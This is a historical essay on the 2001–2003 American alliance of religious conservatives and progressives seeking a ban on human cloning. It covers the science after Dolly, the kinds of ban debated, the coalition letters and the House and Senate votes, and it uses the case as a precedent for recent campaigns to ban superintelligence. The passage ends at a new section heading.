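# Left–right alliances to ban a technology: human cloning and superintelligence

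## What human cloning is and what a ban could cover

Human cloning means making a human embryo whose genes are virtually identical to those of someone who is alive or has lived. No reliable report of a cloned child exists. Cloning people became a political question in February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Nearly everyone in the debate that followed opposed cloning to make children, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. Between 2001 and 2005, religious conservatives and progressive critics of biotechnology, who seldom worked together, both campaigned for a ban. The conservatives were Catholic, evangelical and anti-abortion groups that wanted to outlaw both uses. The progressives included feminists and environmentalists, and most of them supported abortion rights. The United States Congress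 passed no ban, and the United Nations General Assembly produced only a nonbinding declaration. Several other countries did legislate.

A similar alliance formed in 2025 and 2026 to ban superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across essentially all cognitive tasks, though bills and statements define it differently. The cloning campaign is an obvious precedent because it too brought together people from left and right to outlaw something before anyone had made it, and because the research leading towards it also promised benefits that many people wanted. The cloning campaign is over, so its votes, its arguments and the fate of its bans are on record.

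### From Dolly to a human embryo

Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep by somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than an egg or a sperm, and its nucleus holds nearly all of its DNA. Scientists remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a somatic cell. Substances in the egg then reset the transferred nucleus, so that genes that had controlled an udder or skin cell begin to direct the growth of a whole animal.

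In *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) describe how they cloned a sheep from an adult cell at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh. They grew cells from the udder of a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe in dishes, then reduced the nutrient serum for five days so that the cells stopped dividing, because they thought an egg could reset a resting nucleus more easily. They collected unfertilised eggs from Scottish Blackface ewes and removed the chromosomes. Electrical pulses fused each emptied egg with an udder cell and started it dividing, as a sperm normally does. The embryos spent six days in the tied-off oviducts of other sheep, and the team then moved those that had grown properly into the wombs of surrogate mothers.

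Of 277 fused eggs, only 29 became embryos fit to transfer. The team placed these in 13 ewes, one of which became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly on 5 July 1996. The University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly* points out that Dolly had a white face, whereas a lamb related to the surrogate would have had a black one. DNA tests also matched her to the udder cells. Dolly was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell; researchers in Cambridge had cloned a sheep from an embryo's cell in 1984. Using an adult cell makes it possible to copy a known individual rather than an animal that nobody has yet met. The copy is very slightly imperfect because the egg keeps a little of its own DNA outside the nucleus.

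Cloning a human would follow the same steps. A doctor would give a woman hormones to ripen several eggs at once, then collect them. A laboratory would remove each egg's nucleus, replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from the person to be copied, and start the egg dividing with chemicals or an electric current. After about five days the embryo would be a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells whose outer layer forms the placenta and whose inner cluster forms the body. Fertility clinics already collect eggs and place embryos in wombs every day. Only making the cloned embryo is new, and it proved hard. *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* (2015), a survey in The New Atlantis, a journal opposed to cloning, reports that the embryos an American company cloned in 2001 stopped growing at six cells. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon drew stem cells from cloned human embryos in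 2013, and two other teams did so in 2014. Earlier experience had suggested that producing a single line of such cells might take hundreds of eggs, but one of Mitalipov's procedures needed far fewer.

The procedure is the same up to the blastocyst stage, whatever the scientist intends. Reproductive cloning then places the embryo in a womb in the hope that a child will be born, while research cloning takes it apart in the laboratory, chiefly to obtain stem cells. Matoba, Kurotaki and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts*, did both with marmosets, which are small monkeys. They took some of their cloned embryos apart and established seven lines of stem cells. They transferred 12 embryos made by the same method to nine females, but no young resulted. An earlier version of the method had also failed, with 43 embryos transferred to 27 females.

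Birth is still much harder to achieve than the other outcome. In most mammals, only 1 to 3 per cent of attempts by conventional methods end in a live birth, according to *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, a 2024 paper on cloning monkeys. The President's Council on Bioethics, a panel that President George W. Bush set up to advise him, also noted high rates of deformity and disability among surviving clones in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). The Council concluded that nobody could ethically find out whether the method would ever be safe for people, because the experiments needed to make it safe would put children at risk. All its members wanted a ban on reproductive cloning.

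The medical case for research cloning came from work on stem cells. In November 1998 a team at the University of Wisconsin announced that it had isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can become any tissue in the body. Doctors hoped to grow replacement tissue from them, but a patient's immune system may reject a stranger's cells. Stem cells from an embryo cloned from the patient would carry the patient's own nuclear genes and might escape rejection. Extracting the cells destroys the embryo. After the Wisconsin announcement, anyone who proposed a law against cloning was also taking a position on stem cell research.

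Even the vocabulary was disputed. Supporters of research cloning called it "therapeutic cloning". The New Atlantis argued that all cloning is "reproductive", since every successful transfer produces a new human embryo. The Council rejected both terms and used "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research", which are clumsy but describe the purpose of each kind of cloning.

### Four kinds of restriction

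Cloning for research and cloning to produce a child both begin with making a cloned embryo, so legislators had to decide which step to ban. As the President's Council on Bioethics explained, a law that forbids making the embryos, to be sure that no cloned child results, also ends the research, while a law that forbids only transferring them to a womb tacitly approves making them. Outlawing the cloning of "a human being" would not solve the problem, because the two sides disagreed about whether an embryo is one, and "to clone" might mean either making the embryo or bringing a child to birth.

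A total ban forbids anyone to make a cloned embryo for any purpose. The US House of Representatives passed such a bill on 31 July 2001, by 265 votes to 162, with up to ten years in prison and civil penalties of at least $1 million, according to Christianity Today's *Biotech* (2001).

A reproductive-only ban lets scientists make cloned embryos, study them and take them apart, but forbids anyone to implant one in a womb. The National Catholic Register's *Senate Gearing Up for a Battle Over Human Cloning* quoted a Senate bill from Tom Harkin that would make it a crime to implant "the product of nuclear transplantation", a phrase that avoids the word "embryo". Britain combined this type of ban with a licensing system that let researchers keep cloned embryos for no more than fourteen days.

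A moratorium can apply to either act. It prohibits the work for a set time, or until stated conditions are met, and so leaves the final decision to a later legislature. Days after the Dolly announcement, President Bill Clinton asked private laboratories to observe a voluntary moratorium. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised him, proposed in 1997 that Congress ban reproductive cloning with a law that would expire after three to five years. The commission based its reasoning largely on safety, and the evidence on safety could change.

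Withholding public money from cloning does not make it illegal. Clinton barred federal funds for human cloning in March 1997, but the order did not affect private funding. The New Atlantis calls it largely symbolic, since Congress had already refused in 1995 to pay for creating embryos for research. The company whose embryos stopped growing at six cells in 2001 broke no federal law on cloning, because none existed.

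Legislators could combine these tools, since one law can define the illegal act while another governs funding, and either can have an expiry date. The Council counted seven possible policies, some of which relied on regulation instead of prohibition. It also noted that the problem is partly specific to the United States. A country with a general law on embryo research can apply that law to cloned embryos and then add a separate offence of implanting them. The United States had no such law, so every cloning bill had to settle the embryo question on its own.

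### Why each ban had opponents

Abortion opponents regarded a ban on reproductive cloning alone as worse than no law. Richard Doerflinger, deputy director for anti-abortion work at the US Catholic bishops' conference, explained why on the conference's behalf in *How Not to Ban Human Cloning* (2002). He argued that such a bill lets scientists create embryos freely and punishes only the act that would allow one of them to live. Congress would thereby define, for the first time, a class of developing humans "it is a crime not to destroy". He contrasted this with abortion law, which allows the destruction of embryos but does not require it. Opponents came to call such measures "clone and kill" bills.

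The Council made the same observation, writing that a ban on transfer alone would "in effect require, by law, that cloned human embryos be destroyed". Such a ban would not strictly require destruction, since a laboratory could keep an embryo frozen indefinitely, but it would prevent the embryo from being born. The leading Senate bill of 2003 went further and required researchers to destroy cloned embryos at fourteen days. Redrafting a ban on transfer could not meet the objection, because once a cloned embryo exists, the law must either permit its implantation, which almost nobody wanted, or forbid it. Someone who believes the embryo is already a human life therefore needs a total ban, since only that would stop cloned embryos from being created.

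The objection depends on that premise, which some abortion opponents rejected in this case. Senator Orrin Hatch, an abortion opponent and a lead sponsor of the 2003 bill, had concluded that human life requires a mother's womb and does not begin in a petri dish. On that view, the bill required destroying something that was not yet a human life.

Doerflinger also had a practical objection to a ban that takes effect only at implantation. Producing a viable cloned embryo is slow and difficult, he argued, but moving it into a womb takes seconds, and no government would force a woman pregnant with a clone to have an abortion. In Senate testimony, *Cloning and Women's Health* (2003), he added that police would have no reliable way to tell a cloned embryo from an ordinary one in a fertility clinic, since the embryo would most likely die before the test results came back. The sponsors proposed keeping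 cloning research out of laboratories that provide fertility treatment, but he doubted that this would stop anyone from carrying an embryo to a clinic next door.

Although the American Society for Reproductive Medicine supported the bill, its ethics committee conceded part of this complaint, accepting that research cloning was likely to produce knowledge useful for reproductive cloning. But violations of a total ban would also be hard to detect, because enforcement depends on someone knowing what a private laboratory does with its eggs.

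Scientists who hoped to use the technique, and patients who hoped for treatments, thought a total ban would give up far too much. They argued that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would already forbid what everyone feared, and that extending it to the laboratory would only stop the research. The seven members of the President's Council on Bioethics who wanted the work to proceed argued that it might help millions of people with chronic diseases, and that the duty to relieve suffering outweighed the objections. Most of the seven thought the early embryo had some moral worth, so they accepted a fourteen-day limit and strict federal rules. A few thought it deserved no more special treatment than other human cells.

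In 2002, supporters of research cloning had little evidence that it would lead to treatments. Nobody had yet published a report of a cloned human embryo that reached the blastocyst stage, and in some animal experiments even cloned stem cells provoked an immune response. Opponents could say that legislators were weighing the certain destruction of embryos against treatments that might never come. Supporters could fairly reply that a ban would prevent anyone from finding out whether the treatments were possible.

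Ten members of the President's Council on Bioethics recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a four-year moratorium on research cloning. Some of the ten believed that research cloning could never be right and wanted time to persuade the country. Others wanted the government to use the moratorium to build a system of regulation, and thought that scientists would have little reason to help design one while the work remained legal. Elizabeth Blackburn, a biochemist on the Council, opposed even a moratorium, which she wrote "can only be counterproductive". She pointed out that more than half of the members did not think the embryo's status alone made research cloning unethical.

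## How religious conservatives and progressives came to oppose cloning together

The American alliance formed around the Human Cloning Prohibition Act, which Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman from Florida and a physician, introduced in the spring of 2001 with some Democratic support. Senator Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, sponsored it in the Senate. The House passed this total ban in July. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican backed by the biotechnology industry, offered a rival bill that would have banned only reproductive cloning, and only for ten years.

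On 4 June The Bioethics Project (2001), a Washington group, sent President Bush a letter asking him to endorse the Weldon and Brownback bill. The group's chairman, William Kristol, editor of the conservative magazine The Weekly Standard, signed it with Charles Colson, founder of the evangelical organisation Prison Fellowship, James Dobson of Focus on the Family, Richard Land of the Southern Baptist Convention, Kenneth Connor of the Family Research Council, the former education secretary William Bennett and the bioethicist Nigel Cameron. They told Bush that supporters of the alternative knew nobody could enforce it and really wanted to legalise the creation of embryos for research.

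Progressives were organising in the same weeks. Eric Cohen reported in the Washington Examiner's *Knock Off the Cloning* that the Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing House Democrats, had arranged a briefing on "the progressive case against human cloning". Andrew Kimbrell, who ran the International Center for Technology Assessment, a group critical of new technologies, helped organise the briefing. He denied that the bill had anything to do with abortion rights. "If anything, cloning is anti-choice," he told Cohen, because other people might one day copy us without our consent.

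Judy Norsigian, director of the Boston Women's Health Book Collective, recruited other feminists to oppose cloning. The collective's *Our Bodies, Ourselves* was the best-known feminist health manual in the country. The Weekly Standard's *For a Total Ban on Human Cloning* (2001) quotes her telling a House hearing in June that cloning's advocates were borrowing the language of reproductive rights, which she called "a travesty". She argued that ending an unwanted pregnancy is very different from trying to create a genetic duplicate of someone. National Journal reported in August that she had persuaded the biologist Ruth Hubbard and the writers Barbara Seaman and Naomi Klein to join her. Other feminists refused, including Katha Pollitt, a columnist for the left-wing weekly The Nation, who thought the idea that cloning seriously threatened women was "nutty".

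Daniel Callahan, co-founder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, made the most careful case for restricting research. His full argument appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *Human Cloning* (2001), the record of a hearing that began on 7 June. He opposed reproductive cloning because he thought that children have a right to their own genetic identity and that parents should not make children to specification. He did not appeal to the moral status of the embryo. As far as he knew, the federal government had never used criminal law against a particular line of biomedical research, so he accepted that anyone who proposed to do so had to show that the harms were serious, that the ban would not set a dangerous precedent for science, and that the loss of knowledge would be tolerable.

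Callahan thought a ban on research cloning could be justified. He pointed out that the law already forbids experiments on people without their consent, however useful the results might be. Research cloning would also teach scientists most of what they needed for reproductive cloning, so he saw almost no point in banning only reproductive cloning. His weakest argument was about the loss of knowledge, and it might not reassure patients waiting for treatment. He conceded that a ban might slow medical progress, but answered that scientists usually have more than one route to a discovery and that Congress could repeal the ban.

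Leon Kass, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago whom Bush soon chose to chair the President's Council on Bioethics, testified beside Callahan. Kass had once sought a compromise that would ban reproductive cloning and leave the research question open, but had given up. He now insisted that cloning was "not an issue of pro-life versus pro-choice" but about the design and manufacture of children. In a joint article for The New Republic, Kass and Callahan (2001) argued that laboratories could stockpile cloned embryos and trade them out of public view, and that embryos made for one purpose tend to be used for another. Scientists were already doing research on embryos that fertility clinics had created for pregnancies, and embryos cloned for research could likewise be used to start pregnancies. Kass and Callahan also stressed that the bill was narrow. It left scientists free to use stem cells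 from ordinary embryos, and even to create embryos for research by fertilisation. Had it been broader, Norsigian and many of her colleagues, who supported embryonic stem cell research, could hardly have backed it.

By mid-July 2001, activists on both sides of the abortion debate were lobbying together for a ban on human cloning, USA Today reported (Willing 2001, *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning*).

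### Advanced Cell Technology's embryos

On 25 November 2001 Advanced Cell Technology, a company in Worcester, Massachusetts, announced that it had cloned human embryos. *The First Human Cloned Embryo*, in Scientific American, describes the work. The researchers advertised in Boston-area publications for women aged 24 to 32 who already had a child, and the volunteers took hormones to ripen about ten eggs each. The researchers used 71 eggs from seven women before they had a cloned embryo. Eggs that received the nucleus of a skin cell failed to develop. Eggs injected with whole cumulus cells, which nourish the egg in the ovary, did better, but the most advanced embryo stopped at six cells. The researchers wanted stem cells but obtained none, because no cloned embryo reached the blastocyst stage. They supported restricting reproductive cloning until its safety and ethical problems were resolved.

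Many biologists doubted that the company had cloned anything. John Eppig of the Jackson Laboratory explained in Scientific American's *What Clones?* that an egg contains enough stored RNA and protein to divide to the eight-cell stage without instructions from its nucleus. A six-cell embryo was therefore no evidence that the transferred DNA had done anything. Rudolf Jaenisch, a cloning expert at the Whitehead Institute, called the work "the total failure of an experiment". Michael West, the company's president, replied that he had published early to be open about a controversial procedure and to promote research cloning.

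The political reaction did not depend on whether the experiment had worked. Paul Berg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, thought anyone could have predicted a "firestorm" among people who wanted to prohibit the research. Bush called the cloning of an embryo "morally wrong", according to Baptist Press. Five weeks later Kristol's group sponsored a second letter to Bush, signed by more conservatives than the first, including the heads of the National Right to Life Committee, the Christian Coalition and Concerned Women for America. Christianity Today's *Biotech Backlash* reported that many opponents of cloning were joining a new advocacy group, Americans to Ban Cloning.

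Leonard (2002), in *Coalition Urges a Ban on All Human Cloning*, reported for The Boston Globe that the announcement alarmed people on the left who had thought of human cloning as a distant prospect. Advanced Cell Technology gave progressives an example of a private firm that had advertised for women's eggs, made embryos without any federal licence and promised cures it was far from delivering, although the alliance had already been lobbying since July.

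### Who signed what in early 2002

Jeremy Rifkin, president of the Foundation on Economic Trends, had campaigned against biotechnology for more than twenty years. On 23 January 2002 he released a statement supporting legislation against cloning embryos for either reproduction or research. The foundation's *Anti-Cloning Initiative* reproduces the statement and lists its signatories, who included the historian Howard Zinn, the novelist Norman Mailer, the sociologist Todd Gitlin, the writers Naomi Klein and Wendell Berry, the ecological economist Herman Daly, and Susan Yanow of the Abortion Access Project. Norsigian also signed. The signatories acknowledged that they might differ in their "views regarding reproductive issues".

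Rifkin counted 67 signatories, press accounts gave 68, and the foundation's own page has 64. One signatory, Wesley J. Smith, also had ties to the right. Rifkin's list describes him as an author and consumer advocate, but his name is also on the letterhead of Kristol's Bioethics Project. Smith praised the list of "leftist activists" in *Strange Clonefellows*, a Weekly Standard article that the Washington Examiner now carries. He rightly asked whether the two sides could put aside their differences over abortion for long enough to win. Rifkin admitted to him that he was "very uncomfortable" with his new allies.

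Nine environmentalists, including senior figures at Greenpeace USA, the Rainforest Action Network and the Sierra Club, wrote to the Senate on 26 February (Friends of the Earth, *National Environmental Leaders' Letter to the U.S. Senate*, 2002). Asterisks beside seven of the names indicate that their organisations are listed only to identify the signers, so the letter did not commit the Sierra Club to anything.

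The Center for Genetics and Society, a policy group in Oakland, California, gathered the broadest list of signatories. More than a hundred people signed its letter of 19 March, according to its *As Vote Nears, 100 Liberal Leaders and Experts Tell U.S. Senate* (2002). They included Andrew Imparato, president of the American Association of People with Disabilities, and leaders of the California Nurses Association, Physicians for Human Rights and the National Latina Health Organization. Callahan also signed. Seven months earlier he had argued alongside Kass that only a total ban would work, but this letter asked for something milder.

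All of these groups wanted a permanent ban on reproductive cloning. They disagreed about research cloning.

| Date | Signatories | Position on research cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2001 | Kristol, Colson, Dobson and four other conservatives | Permanent ban |
| June 2001 | More than 100 women's health advocates and groups, including Norsigian's | Five-year moratorium |
| 1 January 2002 | A longer list of conservative leaders | Permanent ban |
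| 23 January 2002 | Rifkin and his fellow progressives | Ban |
| 26 February 2002 | Friends of the Earth and other environmentalists | Moratorium while scientists explore alternatives and the government sets up regulation |
| 19 March 2002 | The Center for Genetics and Society's signatories | Moratorium with no end date |

### Each side's reasons

Richard Doerflinger gave the Catholic bishops' reasons to a House subcommittee in *Prohibition on Human Cloning* (2001). Besides objecting to a law that would require people to destroy embryos, he argued that cloning itself was wrong. He said a cloned human being would have the same dignity as anyone else, and for that reason nobody should manufacture one to specifications chosen by others. To keep abortion out of the dispute, he asked his audience to grant only that a cloned embryo deserves as much respect as any other embryo of the same age, "whatever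 that level of respect may be". Many supporters of abortion rights already objected to creating embryos solely for research. The Washington Post had called it "unconscionable" in 1994, and President Clinton had rejected a proposal to fund it.

Progressives who signed Rifkin's statement worried first about women. They wrote that research cloning would create a market for eggs and tempt women into hormone treatment and surgery that could harm them. In *Statement of Judy Norsigian*, Norsigian (2002) told the Senate health committee that doctors would need five to eight million eggs a year, based on a researcher's figure of up to 1.7 million treatments a year and an assumption that each stem cell culture would take three to five cloned embryos. She said most of the women who sold eggs would be poor and many would do it repeatedly, though nobody had adequate long-term safety data on the drugs.

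They also objected to companies owning a stage of human life and the means of producing it. Rifkin's signatories declared themselves "shocked and dismayed" that companies had patented cloned human embryos. Norsigian and Kimbrell told the Senate, more cautiously, that the patent office had indicated it would allow such patents. The signatories linked corporate ownership to eugenics, the early twentieth-century movement to breed better human beings. They expected the new version to be commercial, with parents buying genetic traits for their children. Imparato argued that disabled people, whom earlier eugenicists had singled out, had most to fear from it.

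Out of respect for nature, the environmentalists opposed turning human beings into artefacts. They also opposed making cloned embryos that somebody might later implant, citing the precautionary principle, which requires people to consider the consequences of an action before they take it.

In *Scientific Impact on Cloning Ban*, his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Kimbrell (2002) cited earlier treatments that companies had oversold. He recalled that more than 400 gene therapy trials had not cured a single patient and that an eighteen-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, had died in one of them. He added that fetal tissue transplants had left some people with Parkinson's disease unable to control their movements. He said Congress had hesitated to regulate each technology for fear of delaying cures and was about to make the same mistake with cloning. This history supports close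 regulation of cloning research better than it supports a ban, and Kimbrell told the senators that he could accept research cloning if a strict system tracked every embryo.

The two sides agreed about more than the bill. Both thought that cloning turns having a child into manufacturing one and would lead to genetic selection. Both argued that the law must prevent the creation of cloned embryos, because nobody could control where they went once they existed. Both preferred research on stem cells from adults, or at least wanted scientists to try the alternatives first. Kimbrell's progressive reasons included the question of whether people should create any form of human life solely to exploit and destroy it, a concern Doerflinger shared.

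Norsigian told the senators that she shared the Catholic Church's concerns about inheritable genetic changes and a revival of eugenics, but that she supported taking stem cells from embryos that fertility clinics would otherwise discard. The bishops considered this killing human beings, an objection that was central to the conservative case.

### A ban or a moratorium

Many progressives had practical reasons for wanting a moratorium. Norsigian thought it would take several years to design proper rules for research cloning, and that scientists could meanwhile do the most urgent stem cell work with ordinary embryos. Alexander Capron, a law professor who signed the Center's letter, cited the moratorium that biologists had imposed on their own early experiments in recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) until they could assess the risks. He argued that a pause would give scientists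 an incentive to examine the alternatives and help build a regulatory system. These progressives could drop their opposition once their conditions were met, but a bishop could not, because regulation would not change what an embryo is.

These progressives wanted a moratorium on research, but Leonard reported that none of the pending Senate bills contained one. Brownback rejected the idea, as did Edward Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein, the Democrats sponsoring a ban on reproductive cloning only. An official of the Biotechnology Industry Organization told Leonard that a moratorium on research "is a ban on research". Supporters of a moratorium could criticise both bills, but helping to defeat the Kennedy and Feinstein bill in practice helped Brownback's.

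Conservatives understood how useful opposition from the left was. National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) describes three groups that coordinated by e-mail and small meetings: Americans to Ban Cloning, formed by anti-abortion organisations; Kristol's Stop Human Cloning; and a left-of-centre coalition that wanted a moratorium. The anti-abortion groups played down their own part so that the newcomers could approach liberal senators. Doerflinger said that the left-of-centre groups "add a whole different mode of argument", one that did not rely on opposition to abortion. Arguments were most of what these groups could contribute, since they had only a handful of lobbyists, according to Richard Hayes, the Center's director. Kristol's side, by contrast, had spent well over $100,000 on television advertisements in two states.

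According to The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition*, advertisements by the National Right to Life Committee claimed that environmental and women's health organisations supported Brownback's bill. Rifkin did support it, but Friends of the Earth and Norsigian's group had asked for a moratorium, so it was misleading to present them as backers of a permanent ban on research.

### The attack from the left

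The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, published *Sins of Petition* in 2002 to show that Rifkin's list was weaker than it looked. Its reporter telephoned the signatories. Benjamin Barber, a political scientist, and Stanley Aronowitz, a sociologist who said he received a hundred e-mails a day, could not remember signing. Michael Lerner, editor of the Jewish magazine Tikkun, said he had endorsed more than he believed. Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association, had misread the statement and later signed a petition for the other side. Howard Zinn asked the reporter to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing because "I didn't really know the issues". Elizabeth Fox-Genovese, whom The New York Times had presented as a figure of the left, had voted for Bush.

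Some people also withdrew their names from the Center's letter. The law professor Joel Rogers did so after deciding that the group had the science and the politics wrong. Herbert Gans, a sociologist, withdrew because anti-abortion campaigners had "altered its political meaning". Michael Walzer, editor of the left-wing journal Dissent, had known what he was signing but came to think that signing put him too close to Brownback. Planned Parenthood, the National Organization for Women and the largest environmental groups took no position.

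These interviews are good evidence that many of the famous names had little commitment to the cause. They are less informative about Norsigian, Kimbrell and Friends of the Earth, who had worked on biotechnology for years and could explain exactly what they wanted. Norsigian regretted signing Rifkin's statement, but she had asked for a moratorium before she signed it and kept asking for one afterwards. Ronald Green, a Dartmouth bioethicist and one of the magazine's sharpest critics of the signatories, called their conduct "ethically irresponsible", but he also had a stake in the matter because he chaired the ethics board that had advised Advanced Cell Technology to go ahead.

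The American Prospect also complained that the Center never said when its moratorium should end, which made it hard to tell from a ban. This criticism is fair to the Center's letter but not to the women's health statement, which had a five-year limit, or to the environmentalists, who named conditions. The magazine added that the Food and Drug Administration already claimed authority over reproductive cloning, so cloning was more regulated than the signatories supposed. But it conceded that the agency had no power over basic research with cloned embryos, the work the signatories wanted to stop.

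The Nation's *Attack of the Anti-Cloners* argued on behalf of patients. Its author had spoken to people with Parkinson's disease and parents of paralysed children, who could not believe that Congress might make research into their conditions a crime. The article blamed an alliance of religious zealots and neoconservatives with "a smattering of scientifically befuddled antibiotech progressives". It accepted that people who believe an embryo is a person have a clear reason to oppose research cloning, but argued that secular opponents do not. It held that an embryo in a dish "going nowhere" is not even a potential person, and that a ban on placing it in a womb would be enough to stop cloned babies.

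This is a strong reply to secular conservatives who wrote of embryos as though scientists were dismembering people. It bears much less on Rifkin's fear of corporate control, since the article does not discuss patents. The article also argues that researchers needed thousands of eggs, not the billion or more that the Christian Medical Association had estimated, and that women already sold eggs to infertile couples. But its estimate covers research, while Norsigian was counting the eggs needed to treat patients on a large scale. Harry Griffin of the Roslin Institute, which had cloned Dolly, shared her doubt. He told Scientific American that there were "simply not enough human eggs" for individual treatment of the five million Americans he believed had Parkinson's. So it was hard to believe both that cloning would treat patients on a large scale and that it would need only thousands of eggs,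 unless some new method could treat many more patients with each egg. The article suggested splitting embryos, a technique that scientists were already using in animals.

Progressive critics mostly responded by stressing that they had their own reasons. Norsigian told The Boston Globe that her position had "nothing to do with the moral status of the embryo" and that she was not aligned with anti-abortion groups. The Center for Genetics and Society's *"Strange Bedfellows" and Beyond* complains that most newspapers reported an odd coalition without explaining how the two sides' concerns differed. But one San Francisco Chronicle story on its list, *Odd-Couple Pairing in US Cloning Debate* (Abate, 2001), did explain near the top that the parties opposed cloning "on different grounds", feminists because it might turn eggs and wombs into commodities and abortion opponents for religious reasons.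 Press coverage was only part of the Center's problem. A senator who heard from both sides would remember that they agreed, and conservatives valued the Center's members because they were unlikely allies.

### Rifkin's prediction of a lasting realignment

Most participants treated the alliance as a matter of convenience, but Rifkin argued in "Fusion Biopolitics" (*The Nation*, early 2002) that it was the start of a new politics. He reasoned that the age of biotechnology would produce its own parties and loyalties, as industrial society had. People would divide between those who believed that life has intrinsic value and those who judged it by its usefulness. Social conservatives would break with the free-market right, and left-wing activists with social democratic parties, because their old partners were content to let the market decide. He expected the conservatives and the activists to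 keep disagreeing about much else.

He was right that cloning had split both camps. Greenwood and some of the senators who defended the research were Republicans, and feminists disagreed with one another. The two sides also agreed most closely on inheritable genetic modification and the patenting of life, which were likely to come up again.

The phrase "intrinsic value of life" was a weak point because it meant different things to the two groups. For Doerflinger it meant that nobody may kill an individual embryo for any purpose. For the left, by Rifkin's account, it meant defending the poor, women, animals and the environment. Someone could do all of that while supporting abortion rights and the use of surplus embryos for stem cells, as Norsigian did. The two groups' principles led them both to oppose cloning, but led them to opposite conclusions about using surplus embryos.

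Political alliances have often united people with different principles, but they usually hold because the partners keep wanting the same things. Religious conservatives wanted a permanent ban, while most of the organised progressive groups wanted a pause. Rifkin's prediction depended on future disputes resembling the one over making children to order more than the one over embryos. In 2002 Congress was already considering embryonic stem cell research, which divided the allies along the old left–right line.

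## Why the United States Congress passed no ban, 1997–2007

The alliance had no part in the first attempt to ban human cloning. When the Senate considered the question in February 1998, anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives backed one bill, the biotechnology industry and medical researchers preferred another, and nobody else lobbied visibly, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. The Center later helped build the progressive side of the alliance, so this is an advocate's account, but its vote counts match the official record. Comparing 1998 with 2001–2003 gives a rough measure of what the progressives added.

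### The Senate vote of 1998

President Clinton's March 1997 funding order did not cover private laboratories. In June he sent Congress a bill to ban reproductive cloning for five years, but Congress did not act on it. Members of Congress began to hurry in January 1998, after Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, announced that he meant to clone people.

Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy introduced a bill to ban only reproductive cloning on 3 February. Feinstein set out its terms in the Congressional Record's *The Prohibition on Cloning of Human Being Act of 1998* (1998). The ban would last ten years. Anyone who broke it would pay $1 million or three times the money gained or lost, whichever was greater, and would forfeit any property used in the attempt. The bill would also override state laws that restricted cloning research.

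The Republican bill came from Christopher Bond of Missouri; Bill Frist of Tennessee, the Senate's only physician; and Trent Lott of Mississippi, the majority leader. It was a total ban with no end date. Lisa Seachrist reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld that scientists who defied it would face up to ten years in prison. Lott tried to bring it to the floor within about a week, without a committee hearing. Feinstein objected and began a filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote.

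Most Senate debate has no time limit. Senate Rule XXII allows members to end debate by passing a cloture motion, which needs the votes of three-fifths of all senators, or 60 when every seat is filled. An absent senator therefore has the same effect as a no vote. The House of Representatives has no such requirement, and a simple majority of those voting can pass a bill there. In 1998 senators were still debating whether to take up Lott's bill, and a filibuster can block that step too.

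In the debate of 11 February (*Human Cloning Prohibition Act*, Congressional Record, 1998), Bond argued that nobody could police the implantation of cloned embryos once laboratories were making them. He told his colleagues, "If you vote against cloture, you are saying yes to human cloning." Opponents replied that the bill did not define its main terms, including "embryo", and that no committee had examined it. They were supported by 27 Nobel laureates and 71 patient groups and scientific organisations. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who opposed abortion, listed the members of his family, including himself, who had had cancer. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina, another conservative Republican, said he would not deny his diabetic daughter the possible benefits of the research.

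Forty-two senators, all Republicans, voted to end the debate, 18 short of the 60 Lott needed. Twelve other Republicans and the 42 Democrats present voted against, and four senators were absent. Republicans held 55 seats, so even a united party would have needed five Democrats. A vote against ending the debate did not necessarily mean support for research cloning. Joseph Biden, Robert Byrd and William Roth each said they wanted a ban on cloning human beings but objected to rushing a bill that was a week old.

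The Feinstein and Kennedy bill went to a Senate committee and never came to a vote.

### Two victories in the House

The alliance was active by the time the House passed Dave Weldon's total ban on 31 July 2001. Weldon's bill prohibited making cloned embryos and importing products derived from them, so an American patient could not legally have brought home a treatment that foreign scientists had developed by cloning. James Greenwood offered a substitute that would have banned reproductive cloning for ten years and required researchers who made cloned embryos to register with the government and promise not to start a pregnancy. The House rejected the substitute by 249 votes to 178, according to *Biotech Lobby and Patient Groups Urge Senate to Say Yes* (2002) in NRL News, the newspaper of the National Right to Life Committee, the largest anti-abortion lobby involved in the campaign.

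The House then passed Weldon's bill by 265 to 162, with votes from 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents. Most of the Democrats represented conservative southern and western districts or blue-collar districts elsewhere. The Center for Genetics and Society counted only 12 of them as liberals, eight of whom had perfect voting records on abortion rights. If all 12 had switched, the bill would still have passed by 253 to 174. National Journal credited the left-of-centre lobbyists with winning the votes of almost 20 Democrats who favoured abortion rights, and if 20 had switched, the bill would have passed by 245 to 182. Republicans alone were 14 votes short of the 214 needed, but conservative Democrats more than made up the difference. The bill did not depend on the progressive critics, but they broadened the majority and strengthened its claim to be bipartisan.

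The House passed Weldon's bill again on 27 February 2003, by 241 to 155. It voted down a reproductive-only ban from Greenwood and Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat, by 231 to 174. The margins were similar to those of 2001, so a year and a half of campaigning by both sides had changed little in the House.

### The Senate bills of 2002

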